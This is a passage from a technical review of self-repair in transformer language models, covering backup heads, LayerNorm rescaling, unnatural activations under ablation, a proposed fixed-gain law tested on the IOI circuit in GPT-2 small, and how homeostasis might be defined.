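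Results from models trained from scratch are mixed. With one small design, all three ordinary models showed opposition, but three of the four models without the negative values did not. Neither model in a public pair with 1.3 billion parameters each showed opposition, though the one without the negative values came closer to showing it.

Dam and Gopalakrishnan measured how an MLP layer responds when the previous layer's output is missing from its input. In Llama-3.2-1B, the layer adds a vector in the same direction as the missing output and 0.28 times as long. When the output is present, the layer subtracts 0.22 times that length. The change between the two cases makes up for half of the missing output, measured along that direction rather than in logits. This result also offers a simple explanation for the aligned outputs that Patrawala and colleagues saw after removing a layer's output.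 The next layer may have been adding in that direction all along, while its resistance to the previous layer's output hid the addition.

This also helps explain how GPT-2 can repair itself even though its neighboring layers don't oppose each other overall. An MLP layer can resist the output of earlier layers while adding at least as much in the same direction for other reasons. GPT-2 and Pythia have no gates, but in the versions Dam and Gopalakrishnan tested, active neurons that write in the opposite direction to the one they read produce similar resistance.

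Resistance to almost any direction is a much less specific form of anti-erasure than copy suppression. It doesn't require a component that detects overconfident predictions, and it would partly offset the loss of a head regardless of what that head wrote. Ahmad and colleagues generalize the idea further, to a fixed proportional response. Dam and Gopalakrishnan did not ablate individual heads, so it is still unknown how much self-repair comes from this resistance. Ablating the same heads in their altered Qwen model and in the ordinary version would give a first estimate.

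## The view that normalization and unnatural activations produce the effect

Some self-repair can occur without any other head or neuron changing its output. Ablating a head usually shrinks the residual stream, so the final LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and scales up the other components' contributions to the logits. The correct token's logit then falls by less than the head's direct effect.

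Rushing and Nanda had expected heads and MLP layers to account for nearly all self-repair, but found that this side effect produces a sizeable part of it. They also warn that an ablation can put a network into a state that no text would produce, so other cases of self-repair may also be side effects of the method.

### How a smaller divisor raises a logit

LayerNorm subtracts the average of the stream's entries from each entry, then divides by their standard deviation, which is proportional to the length of the centered vector. RMSNorm skips the subtraction, but the argument is the same. The learned weights that follow can be folded into the unembedding matrix, which leaves only the division. The divisor is *S* in the intact run and *S*′ in the ablated run.

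Consider a head in the last layer of a Pythia model, where only the final normalization comes after it. Let *x* be the intact stream, *w* the direction that raises the correct token's logit, and Δ*h* the change in the head's output. The two logits are

before: (*x*·*w*) / *S*

after: (*x*·*w* + Δ*h*·*w*) / *S*′

Rushing and Nanda measure direct effects with the intact divisor, so ΔDE is (Δ*h*·*w*) / *S*. The logit after ablation is therefore *S*/*S*′ times the sum of the old logit and ΔDE. Subtracting the old logit gives their formula:

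Δlogit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1)·logit + (*S*/*S*′)·ΔDE

The first term is the amplification of the existing logit, and the second is the loss of the head's own contribution, slightly enlarged. If the divisor stays the same, only ΔDE remains. Subtracting ΔDE from both sides gives the self-repair that an experimenter would measure:

self-repair = (*S*/*S*′ − 1)·(logit + ΔDE)

The second bracket contains the contribution of all the other components. Normalization rescales it whether or not any of those components could perform the ablated head's function.

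In an invented example, the correct token has a logit of 12 and the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5.

| *S*/*S*′ | Δlogit | Apparent self-repair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | −0.73 | −0.23 |
| 1.00 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 1.02 | −0.27 | 0.23 |
| 1.043 | about 0 | 0.50 |
| 1.053 | +0.11 | 0.61 |

With a ratio of 1.02, the logit falls by only 0.27, and nearly half of the head's contribution seems to have been repaired. This small change in scale matters because it applies to the whole logit, which is 24 times as large as the head's direct effect. If the stream shrinks by 5 percent, as in the last row, the logit rises.

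Normalization widens the gaps between logits, so the model does become more confident, and the effect isn't just a measurement error. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, a ratio of 1.02 adds 0.2 to the gap between two tokens that are 10 logits apart. But normalization doesn't change the order of the tokens, so if an ablation gives a wrong token a higher logit than the right one, a smaller divisor widens that gap too.

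### Why the stream shrinks

The squared length of the stream shows when an ablation shrinks it. Write the stream as *r* + *h*, where *h* is the head's output and *r* is everything else. The squared length is

|*r*|² + 2 *r*·*h* + |*h*|²

Zero ablation removes the head's output *h* and leaves the rest of the stream, *r*, with squared length |*r*|². The stream shrinks unless *h* pointed strongly against *r*. Resample ablation replaces *h* with another vector *n*, which adds 2 *r*·*n* + |*n*|² to the squared length. If *n* is about as long as *h*, then |*n*|² and |*h*|² cancel when we compare the stream before and after ablation, and the stream shrinks only if *h* was more closely aligned with *r* than *n* is.

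That is likely on the tokens researchers usually select. A head with a high direct effect strongly promotes the correct token, and other components probably promote it too. There is no reason to expect an output taken from unrelated text to point the same way.

Rushing and Nanda checked this for head 11.2 in Pythia-160M, which they chose because it shows the effect clearly. They ran the model on a million tokens and kept the 2 percent of tokens where the head's direct effect was highest. The ratio *S*/*S*′ was above 1 on 90.66 percent of these tokens with resample ablation, 98.75 percent with mean ablation and 100 percent with zero ablation.

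For another last-layer head in the same model, zero ablation often raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token. Only normalization follows that head, so no other component could have responded. But zero ablation isn't always so extreme. In GPT-2 small, it changed the scale much more than the other two methods did for one last-layer head, but all three methods had similar effects for another.

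### How much of self-repair is normalization?

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization makes up for about 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average in many layers across the models they tested. They call the figure directional rather than precise because of how they calculated it.

On each selected token, they divided the repair from normalization by the head's direct effect. Some of the percentages were enormous, so they clipped them all to between 0 and 100 before averaging. An average of 30 percent could then mean that normalization repairs 30 percent of the direct effect on every token, or that it more than replaces the head's contribution on three tokens out of ten and does nothing, or makes things worse, on the other seven.

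The paper also calculates the percentage as a share of the direct effect but discusses it as a share of self-repair. If later components and normalization together restored 60 percent of a direct effect, and normalization supplied 30 percentage points of that, normalization would account for 30 percent of the direct effect but half of the self-repair.

The share also depends on what is measured. Normalization only rescales the support that remains after the ablation, so it can do little when the ablated heads supplied nearly all of it. On the prompts of Gong and colleagues, the three name movers in GPT-2 small directly contributed 2.52 of an average logit difference of 2.57. If nothing else changed, ablating them would leave about 0.05 for the final LayerNorm to amplify. The logit difference after ablation was 2.29. The LayerNorm's divisor would have to shrink about fortyfold to produce that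 from 0.05, so final normalization alone can't explain the original case of self-repair.

### Holding normalization fixed

LayerNorm also rescales the residual stream before each attention and MLP layer, so an ablation can change the inputs and outputs of later heads. To remove this influence, Gong and colleagues recorded the divisor of every LayerNorm in GPT-2 small during the intact run and reused it after the ablation. They had already ranked heads by how much more ablating each one matters once the name movers are removed, and they repeated the ranking with the divisors fixed.

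The known backup heads became easier to distinguish from other heads. The probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above another head rose from 0.941 to 0.983, or to 0.978 when the researchers also froze the average that LayerNorm subtracts. The backups kept about 81 percent of their growth in importance. For the other heads, average growth fell from roughly zero to clearly negative, so normalization had been hiding a decline in their importance.

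The control rules out normalization as the main source of the backups' growth, though normalization may have supplied about a fifth of it. The 81 percent measures how strongly ablating the backups changes the output, not how many logits they restore. It also comes from one task in one small model, and is weak evidence about typical late heads on ordinary text, where Rushing and Nanda found their 30 percent.

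Ahmad and colleagues tested normalization differently. They took pairs of statements, one true and one false, and replaced the activations of one or two important neurons with their values on the opposite statement. They then measured how much the contributions of later neurons to the model's verdict changed.

If only the final divisor had changed, each contribution would be multiplied by the same positive number, so its sign would stay the same and amplification would make a negative contribution more negative. But on true statements, one neuron's contribution to the correct verdict in Gemma-2-9B went from -1.42 logits to +0.47.

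The researchers also measured the divisor on 50 pairs each in Llama, Gemma and Qwen, and calculated how much of the change in three prominent neurons it could explain. The largest share was 4.5 percent, for a neuron in Qwen when they pushed the signal four times as far as in an ordinary swap. In half of the cases, the change expected from normalization was in the wrong direction.

This doesn't contradict the estimate of 30 percent. A swap replaces one signal with another, so it doesn't necessarily shorten the stream. In Gemma and Qwen, the stream became longer on true statements at the larger doses, so normalization weakened the surviving contributions. Ahmad and colleagues accept that deletion usually shrinks the stream and that deletion experiments still need a control with a frozen divisor. Their limit of 4.5 percent applies to swaps in a few selected neurons, not to the ablation of attention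 heads.

### Neurons that use the divisor

Training appears to have produced some neurons that use LayerNorm's divisor, which is a reason not to treat the LayerNorm share of self-repair as an artifact and subtract it from every result. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) examines one such group, called entropy neurons, which control how widely a model spreads probability over possible next tokens.

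These neurons are in the last MLP layer and have unusually large output weights, but their output does little to raise one token's logit over another's. They write in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero. GPT-2 small has about a dozen such directions among the 768 dimensions of its residual stream. Writing in them increases the norm of the residual stream, so LayerNorm divides everything by a larger number and the logits move closer together. The model becomes less confident, but its top token usually stays the same.

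To test this, Stolfo and colleagues mean-ablated six entropy neurons in GPT-2 small, both with the final normalization divisor free to change and with it frozen. Freezing the divisor removed most of the ablation's effect on the model's loss for some of these neurons, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. The researchers also found entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma and Llama 2 models. Training normally penalizes large weights, so the persistence of these neurons' large weights suggests that the neurons are useful.

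One of them, neuron 11.2378 in GPT-2 small, slightly increases the loss when the model is right but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. For example, after "Mes", the model wrongly predicted "otherapy", and the neuron reduced the model's confidence in that prediction.

The neuron is especially active when text repeats. The researchers showed the model 100 tokens followed by the same 100 tokens again, which makes the second half easy to predict. When they stopped the neuron from rising above its average activation in the first half, the entropy of the model's predictions fell by up to 70 percent, meaning the model became much more confident.

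This activity depends on earlier attention heads. Stolfo and colleagues disabled induction heads, which predict repeated text, by forcing them to attend only to the first token. Disabling head 5.1 substantially reduced the neuron's activation. Also disabling two other induction heads brought the activation close to its level before the repetition began.

Self-repair through normalization can therefore be learned. When the induction heads are missing, the entropy neuron writes less, so the divisor shrinks and the remaining logits grow. Under Rushing and Nanda's breakdown, almost all of this growth would count as LayerNorm's effect because the neuron has almost no direct effect, even though its response caused the change.

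No one has measured how much of the LayerNorm share of self-repair comes from entropy neurons. They can't contribute when the ablated head is in the last layer of a Pythia model, because no neuron receives that head's output. For earlier heads, and for all heads in GPT-2, the share may combine simple rescaling with learned control of confidence by these neurons. Ablating a head while holding the entropy neurons at their normal activations would separate the two effects.

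### Activations that no text produces

Researchers can calculate the side effect of normalization, but it is harder to know how the rest of a network responds to unnatural activations, because training never required the model to behave sensibly after an experimenter replaced part of its computation. Freezing LayerNorm doesn't fully solve this, because it combines a divisor from one run with a residual stream from another, which the model never does by itself.

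Even resample ablation, which inserts an output that the head really produces, can create an unnatural combination of activations. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, illustrate this with activations that fill a disc of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on the disc's edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 41 percent farther from the center than the edge is. Similarly, heads' outputs normally vary together, but an ablation changes one while leaving others as they were.

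Grant and colleagues also built a small network in which an intervention activates a hidden unit that no natural input activates. The network has three hidden units and classifies an input as A when its total score is positive. The intervention is meant to turn class B inputs into class A by adding the average difference between the two classes.

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
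| Class A, first case | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second case | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, both cases | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first case, altered | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second case, altered | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both altered inputs produce the intended answer, but the first does so only through unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. An experimenter might well call unit 3 a dormant backup. When Grant and colleagues moved the altered activations back into the range spanned by natural class A examples, unit 3 became inactive and the score no longer indicated class A.

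They found unnatural activations in real models with three common methods, none of which ablates whole heads. They stress that such activations are often harmless and that the risk depends on the claim being made. For self-repair, the observation that a logit fell by only 0.2 after an ablation holds no matter how unnatural the activations were, but the claim that the model has a mechanism for replacing the missing head needs more support.

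### The dispute over dormant pathways

Researchers have debated a similar problem in subspace patching, which replaces a component's activation along only one direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, warn that subspace patching can succeed by activating a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

Their simplest example is a network that copies its input *x*. Its three hidden units have the values *x*, 0 and *x*, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit therefore doesn't affect the output, and the second could but is zero for every input. Suppose the input is 1 and an experimenter patches in the value for an input of 5, along a direction that combines the first two units equally. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch gives exactly the output for an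 input of 5, although the network normally carries the information through the third unit.

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, in which a dormant pathway can make an unimportant component look important. They report a similar case in GPT-2 small on IOI sentences, where a direction in one MLP layer seemed to encode the order of the names, although that layer contributes almost nothing to the circuit. They regard the Hydra effect as the opposite kind of error, since compensation can hide a component's importance.

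Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that these pathways should not be called illusions, because they are facts about the network that interpretability methods should be able to discover. They also show that the proposed test for illusions can fail. The test removes the part of a direction that the next layer ignores and checks whether the patch still works. In the copying network, it rejects even the third unit, which does carry the signal, because patching what is left of that direction gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

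They also consider the evidence from real models weak. In the MLP layers tested on IOI sentences, patching produced the intended answer at most 4.2 percent of the time, while GPT-2 solves the ordinary task 91.6 percent of the time. Makelov and colleagues had instead relied mainly on the average change in the logit difference.

Both sides accept that an intervention can send a signal along a route that the model doesn't use in an ordinary run. They disagree about whether finding such a route is useful for understanding the model. Their dispute is about single directions, but the same question arises for backup heads. A head that takes over only after an ablation shows what the network can do, but not that the network ever does it on real text.

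Rushing and Nanda recommend keeping interventions closer to normal operation by freezing LayerNorm, changing only selected paths between components or avoiding zero ablation. Grant and colleagues suggest reporting how far an intervention moves activations from their natural range. They also suggest repeating the intervention in different contexts, since an altered activation may be harmless in one context and change the answer in another.

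Some of the evidence for self-repair avoids the problem of unnatural activations. McDougall and colleagues showed from the weights, without ablation, that name movers steer later heads, and the backups also copy names in ordinary text. Ahmad and colleagues swapped in values that each neuron takes on a real statement, and later neurons still compensated, though the combination of activations may be new to the model. Unnatural activations are a more serious concern for results based on zero ablation alone, especially when nobody has observed the compensating component doing the same job in an intact model.

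## Do compensating heads switch on, or were they pushing all along?

In the toy model of McGrath and colleagues, a later component compensates for an ablation either by always canceling the earlier component's contribution or by acting only when the earlier component is missing. A canceling component should be recognizable by its negative contribution in the intact run, unless it also supports the answer independently of the earlier one. Suppose a later head always adds 1 logit for the right name and subtracts whatever an earlier head contributes. When the earlier head contributes 1 logit, the later head's net contribution is zero, so it looks like a head that acts only when the earlier one is missing.

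Ablating the earlier head doesn't settle the matter either. The table compares this head with a true reserve (both are invented).

| Strength of the earlier head's signal | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution of a head that subtracts in proportion | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Contribution of a head that switches on | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An ablation study covers only the first and last columns, where the two heads are identical. To tell them apart, a researcher has to weaken the earlier signal in steps.

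### Every ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues did this by placing all interventions on a single scale. They work with pairs of opposite inputs, such as a true statement and a false version of it. Suppose a component has the activation *a* on the input under test and *a*′ on its opposite. Let *m* be the midpoint between the two values and Δ the difference *a*′ − *a*. Setting the component to some value *v* then gives it the dose

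λ(*v*) = 2(*m* − *v*) / Δ

At a dose of +1 the component has its normal value, and at −1 it has its value on the opposite input. At 0 its value is midway between these, so it no longer distinguishes the two inputs.

If a component's value is 3 on a true statement and 1 on the false version, the midpoint is 2, and Δ for the true statement is 1 − 3 = −2.

| Value given to the component | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
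|---|---|---|
| 3 | +1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | +1 |
| 0 (zero ablation) | −2 | +2 |

Zero ablation lands at −2 on the true statement, which is past full reversal, and at +2 on the false statement, which doubles the signal it was meant to remove. The ablation makes the component useless for telling the two statements apart, since its reading is now the same on both, but it does so by overshooting in opposite directions.

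Mean ablation comes closer to the neutral dose on average, if the reference texts contain as many true statements as false ones. Individual pairs can still be far off, because the formula divides by the pair's own contrast. When the component barely differs within a pair, the dose can be very large, up to 5.1 in either direction in Ahmad and colleagues' data. In resample ablation, the dose depends on the donor text. A donor of the same kind changes almost nothing, while one of the opposite kind produces a full swap. If later components respond in proportion to the dose, some of the scatter in published self-repair measurements may come from unintended variation in dose.

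### A fixed gain

To measure what a later component contributes at a given dose, Ahmad and colleagues run the model on both statements of a pair, with the earlier component set to that dose each time. They then replace the later component's activation with the one it had on the opposite statement. The contribution *E* is how much this reduces the model's preference for the right verdict. *E* is positive if the component was supporting the right verdict and negative if it was opposing it.

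Their proposed law is a straight line:

*E*(λ) = own + γλ

"Own" is what the component contributes when the earlier signal is neutral, using information from elsewhere. The gain γ measures how its contribution changes with the earlier signal. A component with a negative γ is a counterweight, because it contributes more as the signal weakens. One with a positive γ is a relay, which passes the signal on and contributes less when the signal is gone. The intact model has a dose of +1, so the contribution there is own + γ.

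Two neurons in Mistral-7B show how different counterweights can look.

| Neuron | own | γ | Intact (+1) | Neutral (0) | Reversed (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 31, neuron 8773 | −0.393 | −0.398 | −0.79 | −0.39 | 0.01 |
| Layer 24, neuron 4907 | 0.095 | −0.093 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

(The last three columns come from the fitted lines.) The neuron in layer 31 opposes the right verdict in the intact model and stops when the signal is reversed, much like the erasing layers in Chinchilla. The neuron in layer 24 contributes almost nothing in the intact model and begins to help when the signal weakens. Someone running an ablation study could easily classify it as a dormant backup, but it follows the same law. Part of the disagreement over dormancy is therefore about definitions, since a head whose two tendencies cancel makes no net contribution but still responds to the signal.

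### Tests on true and false statements

Ahmad and colleagues tested the law on four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which judged whether simple factual statements were true. In each model, one or two core neurons carried 53 to 57 percent of the effect on the verdict, and the researchers varied the dose of these neurons.

The later components were chosen in advance from the weights alone, by looking for neurons and other fixed output directions that promote or suppress words such as "true", "wrong" and "fake". Of the 81 candidates that the core could reach, 68 had a gain reliably different from zero: 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. This ratio is weak evidence about the models as a whole, because the candidates were all selected for their effect on words used to express the verdict.

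The strongest counterweight in Qwen opposed the right verdict by about 2.9 logits in the intact model, and by only 0.5 after a full swap of the core. This component was already pushing against the answer and pushed less after the swap, rather than switching on.

In the main test, the researchers fitted the line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then predicted the contributions at +½ and −½ before measuring them. The predictions explained from 65 percent of the variance in Mistral to 91 percent in Llama. This required separate "own" terms for true and false statements. With a single term, the predictions for Mistral were worse than guessing each component's average.

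The gains also partly reflect the weights. For each later component, Ahmad and colleagues measured how closely the direction the core writes in matches the directions the component reads from. The better the match, the larger the gain tended to be, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. But the match predicts neither the sign of the gain nor its exact size. It also correlates about as well with a component's contribution in the intact model, so it is evidence of a strong connection between the core and the component, but not specifically of opposition.

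The same components responded in the base models, before instruction tuning, and under a quite different disturbance that the researchers trained for the purpose, so the swap itself probably didn't create them.

The law can hold in a model where the components it describes repair very little. In Llama, the strongest counterweight changed by about 0.07 logits, while a full swap erased about 2 logits per statement. In Gemma, one counterweight restored 17 percent of what the swap erased on true statements and 25 percent on false ones.

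One result also suggests that the gains are not entirely fixed. In the models with two core neurons, changing both at low doses moved the later components by more than the sum of the separate effects, whereas independent fixed gains would have produced only that sum.

### The same heads under a swap and a removal

The most useful test is on the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, because Gong and colleagues described that circuit's backup heads as dormant. Ahmad and colleagues took 300 pairs of IOI sentences with the two names exchanged. They moved the outputs of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 in steps toward their outputs on the other sentence in each pair and measured ten heads in the two layers above.

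Seven of the ten heads followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. The negative head 10.7, which suppresses copied names, had by far the largest gain at −0.886. The largest gain for any backup head was −0.127. The other negative head, 11.10, had a curved response, apparently because it depends on what head 10.7 does. Its response became nearly straight when the researchers included 10.7 in the swap.

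A head tended to gain more when the name movers' output more closely matched its query weights, which determine where it attends (rank correlation 0.82). The match with its key and value weights showed no clear relationship to the gain. Ten heads are a small sample, but the result agrees with what McDougall and colleagues found about how name movers steer later heads.

Ahmad and colleagues label seven of their ten heads as backups, but one of these, 11.6, is not among the eight backups that Wang and colleagues identified. Of those eight, the swap cannot affect 9.0 and 9.7 because they are in layer 9, and 10.1 and 10.6 showed no measurable coupling. The law therefore holds for four of the original eight. It also holds for 11.6, 10.7 and the third name mover, 10.0, which Gong and colleagues had removed along with the other two name movers.

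In a third, independent study, *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measured how much each head helps GPT-2 small on IOI sentences, both with the name movers intact and with all three ablated. They replaced each ablated head's output with the one it produces on a sentence with three unrelated names.

| Head | Gain γ under the swap | Head's effect on the logit difference, before and after ablating the name movers |
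|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | Out of reach | About the same |
| 10.1 | −0.004 (not reliably different from zero) | About the same |
| 10.2 | −0.084 | Rises from 0.05 to 0.31 |
| 10.6 | −0.012 (not reliably different from zero) | Rises by 0.10 |
| 10.10 | −0.018 | About the same |
| 11.2 | −0.127 | Rises from −0.36 to 0.24 |
| 11.9 | −0.018 | Rises by 0.07 |
| 10.7 (negative head) | −0.886 | Rises from −1.25 to 0.27 |

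The two studies used different interventions and agree on which heads respond most. They also show that the eight backups have no common behavior. Head 11.2 works against the right name in the intact model and for it afterward, so it was certainly pushing all along, in the wrong direction. Head 10.2 is the closest thing to a dormant backup, with a small effect that grows sixfold. Heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 help about as much whether or not the name movers are there. These three are among the four backups that most resemble name movers, and by this measure they neither switch on nor get released. (The measure includes the reactions of later heads, which could hide a rise in a head's own output.)

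Still, the swap leaves much unexplained. The gains of the four original backups that follow the law add up to about −0.25, so taking the two name movers from normal to neutral should raise the backups' combined contribution by about 0.25 logits. When Gong and colleagues removed all three name movers, the direct contribution of the eight backups rose by 1.11. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because only one includes the reactions of later heads, and the third name mover could still compensate in the swap. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that removing name movers has an effect that swapping them does not.

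A plausible reason is that the swapped name movers keep copying names throughout the tested range. At a dose of −1, they copy "John" as strongly as they normally copy "Mary", and at the neutral dose they write an average of the two. The swap will affect a backup that responds to which name was copied, but it may not affect one that responds only to whether any name was copied. Backups would respond in this second way if, as Rushing and Nanda suggest, earlier heads mark a task as complete, because the swap would leave that mark in place.

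The results for the weakest heads also depend on details of the analysis. When Ahmad and colleagues changed the reference value for measuring a head's contribution, all ten heads had a reliable gain. When they left out the data from the intact model, two of the ten no longer had a reliable gain, but a head too early in the network to receive the swapped signal did. We can therefore be much more confident in the large gains of 10.7 and 11.2 than in the distinction between a gain of −0.018 and no gain.

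### A gain that depends on the rest of the model

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also show that the effect of a head can depend heavily on what the rest of the model is doing. Removing name mover 9.9 from an otherwise normal IOI run lowered the logit difference by 0.29. When they did the reverse, and inserted the head's normal output into a run on unrelated names, the logit difference rose by 2.58. They call the gap between the two numbers the interaction effect:

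interaction = effect of removing the head from a normal run − effect of adding it to a run on the other input

For head 9.9, this comes to 0.29 − 2.58, or about −2.28 using the unrounded values. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is zero if everything after the head responds linearly. In a network of components with fixed gains, the head would have the same effect in both runs. Such a network could still repair itself, because a later component that subtracts 70 percent of a signal in every context also reduces the effect of losing that signal.

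In GPT-2 small, the context clearly matters, and the opposition to head 9.9 seems to appear only in some texts. One likely reason is that copy suppression needs something to attend to. If head 9.9 promotes "Mary" in a sentence that doesn't contain the name, head 10.7 has no "Mary" to attend to and so can't suppress it. Other name movers also promote "Mary" in the normal run, but not in the run without the name.

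When Vaidyanathan and colleagues moved the output of each of six heads gradually from its normal value to its replacement, the interaction grew roughly in proportion. A response can be close to proportional in one context and still have a different slope in another. "Fixed gain" is therefore a fair description of how a component responds to a stronger or weaker signal on one kind of input, but a poor description of the component in general.

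Their work also suggests that we should expect straight lines when the two inputs in a pair are nearly alike, because interactions are then small. The interactions almost disappeared on IOI sentences that were identical except that the two names were swapped. Ahmad and colleagues used that kind of pair in GPT-2, and their true and false statements also differ only in a single fact. Wang and colleagues discovered the backups using replacements based on unrelated names, which produce large interactions.

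### Does a straight line mean passive release?

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that apparent self-repair is "the passive release of a pre-existing coupling", but a linear relationship is weaker evidence for this than it seems.

The line is an approximation. The doses of +½ and −½ lie between the doses used for the fit, so almost any smooth curve would predict them fairly well. Ahmad and colleagues report that joining the neighboring measurements with straight segments gave about a quarter of the line's squared error, and a quadratic curve gave about a sixth. The data do curve, but so little that the estimated gains are almost unchanged.

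Beyond a dose of −1 (full reversal), the responses flatten, and only 10 of the 68 coupled components stayed linear. Conventional ablations often fall beyond that point, as zero ablation did in the worked example. Mean ablation puts name mover 9.9 outside the range from −1 to +1 on 8 percent of the IOI pairs, and name mover 9.6 on 40 percent. The law is supposed to explain these ablations, but it doesn't cover them on many prompts.

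A switch can also look straight if one sees only its middle. Suppose a head divides its attention between two names, and the gap between their scores equals the dose. A softmax turns the gap into these shares for one of the names:

| Dose | +1 | +½ | 0 | −½ | −1 | −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual share | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Straight line through +1, 0 and −1 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.27 | −0.19 |

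The two rows agree to two decimal places within the tested range, but beyond it the real response levels off. Ahmad and colleagues saw the same general pattern. The coupling in the IOI circuit runs through the queries, which act through a softmax, so a soft switch like this is a plausible explanation.

Each point on the lines for the four larger models is an average over roughly 500 pairs of statements. If a component switched on abruptly, but at a different dose for each pair, the averages could still fall on a straight line.

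Measuring a contribution as the difference between two statements can also hide a kink. The component that reads 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one could feed a later neuron that outputs 0 when the reading is below 2 and rises one for one above that. At a dose of +½, the readings are 2.5 and 1.5, so the neuron outputs 0.5 and 0, a difference of 0.5. At −½, the readings swap and the difference is −0.5. The difference always equals the dose, so the plot is straight even though the neuron outputs 0 on each statement for half of the range. This problem affects the tests on the four larger models. In GPT-2 small, the researchers compared each head with a fixed value from the intact model, so such a kink would be visible. The GPT-2 lines are therefore better evidence about shape, although they come from a smaller model and fewer heads.

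None of this shows that the compensating components switch on only after ablation, but it does show that linearity is the wrong test. With frozen weights, every response is in a sense already in place. The better test is whether a component responds to small changes around the normal state. If the signal weakened slightly, a component that was already counteracting it would respond, but one held strictly in reserve would not.

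The evidence favors Ahmad and colleagues on that question, at least on average. When Gong and colleagues scaled down the name movers in four steps, the first step produced about a quarter of the total rise in the backups' importance. McDougall and colleagues' analysis of the weights supports the same view.

Ahmad and colleagues write that a component with almost no coupling in the intact model, which becomes active only under ablation, would be "genuine gating", and that their results don't rule it out. Their evidence comes from one main task, with the verdict read at a single token, and from ten heads on a second task. The large neurons in the verdict task and heads 10.7 and 11.2 were very probably pushing all along. The question is still open for head 10.6, which barely reacts to the swap but does react to the ablation.

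### An experiment that would decide it

The obvious experiment is to weaken and swap the same heads in the same model. A researcher would scale down the outputs of all three name movers in GPT-2 small together, in small steps starting very close to the normal value. In a separate series, the researcher would keep the outputs at full strength but move them from "Mary" to "John". The researcher would plot a separate curve for each backup head on each prompt, since averaging could smooth out a threshold, and freeze the LayerNorm divisors, since normalization could do the same.

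| If a backup... | Scaling the name movers down | Moving them from "Mary" to "John" |
|---|---|---|
| opposes the particular name copied | Contribution rises from the first step | Contribution rises from the first step |
| responds to whether any name has been copied | Contribution rises from the first step | Little change while a name is still copied at full strength |
| waits until the name movers fail | No change at first, then a jump | No change unless the swap counts as a failure |
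| works independently of the name movers | No change | No change |

The second series should rescale the mixture of the two outputs to normal strength. A plain average would copy both names at half strength, and a backup head might respond to that as a weaker signal.

A companion experiment would leave the name movers running and hide their output only from one backup head's queries. If the name movers normally suppress that backup, its contribution should rise at once, even though the model is otherwise intact. Gupta and colleagues found no rise in a similar test on Pythia. In GPT-2 small, where the weights suggest a direct link, a rise would be strong evidence that the name movers were suppressing the backup before any ablation.

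## Would this count as homeostasis?

A component can be part of a regulator even if it is always active. An air conditioner in a hot climate may run all day, holding the temperature steady by varying how hard it works. So the model might still be regulating something even if its compensating components respond in fixed proportion to an earlier signal. That depends on what regulation requires, which physiologists and engineers have debated for a century.

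### What homeostasis requires

The physiologist Walter Cannon coined the word "homeostasis" in 1926 for the way the body keeps its internal conditions fairly steady. *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon* (Bechtel and Bich, 2024) explains that Cannon meant a range rather than an exact value. His example was blood sugar, which normally varies between 70 and 130 milligrams per deciliter. Above that range, some of the sugar passes into spaces in the tissues, and the liver and muscles store some as glycogen. Below it, glycogen turns back into sugar, and serious symptoms appear only when blood sugar falls to about 45 milligrams per deciliter.

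The founders of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, had a narrower idea, negative feedback, in which a mechanism detects a departure from a target and acts to reduce it. Norbert Wiener and two coauthors wrote in 1943 that "all purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feedback", and many textbooks now define homeostasis in terms of negative feedback. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) says a regulator keeps essential variables within acceptable states despite disturbances. The theory does not specify which states are acceptable, since they vary by system (an incubator must stay hot and a refrigerator cold).

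A strict definition has six criteria:

1. **Variable:** there is a quantity that the system keeps steady.
2. **Target:** there is a value or range at which the system keeps it.
3. **Sensing:** something in the system responds to departures from the target.
4. **Opposition in both directions:** the response lowers the variable when it is too high and raises it when it is too low.
5. **Loop:** the response changes the variable, and the regulator then senses the new value.
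6. **History:** evolution, design or training favored the mechanism because it regulates.

The last criterion comes from philosophers who define a part's function as the effect that explains why the part exists. A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts.

Not everyone requires all six. Bechtel and Bich describe a long dispute over whether the target must exist as a physical part. The physiologist H. T. Hammel located the set point for body temperature in a region of the hypothalamus, but later critics argued that this region doesn't compare the temperature with any reference. Others infer a set point from behavior by checking whether an animal defends a particular value. Some of Cannon's examples involve no comparison either, since sugar flows into the tissue spaces when there is a lot of it and back out when there is less.

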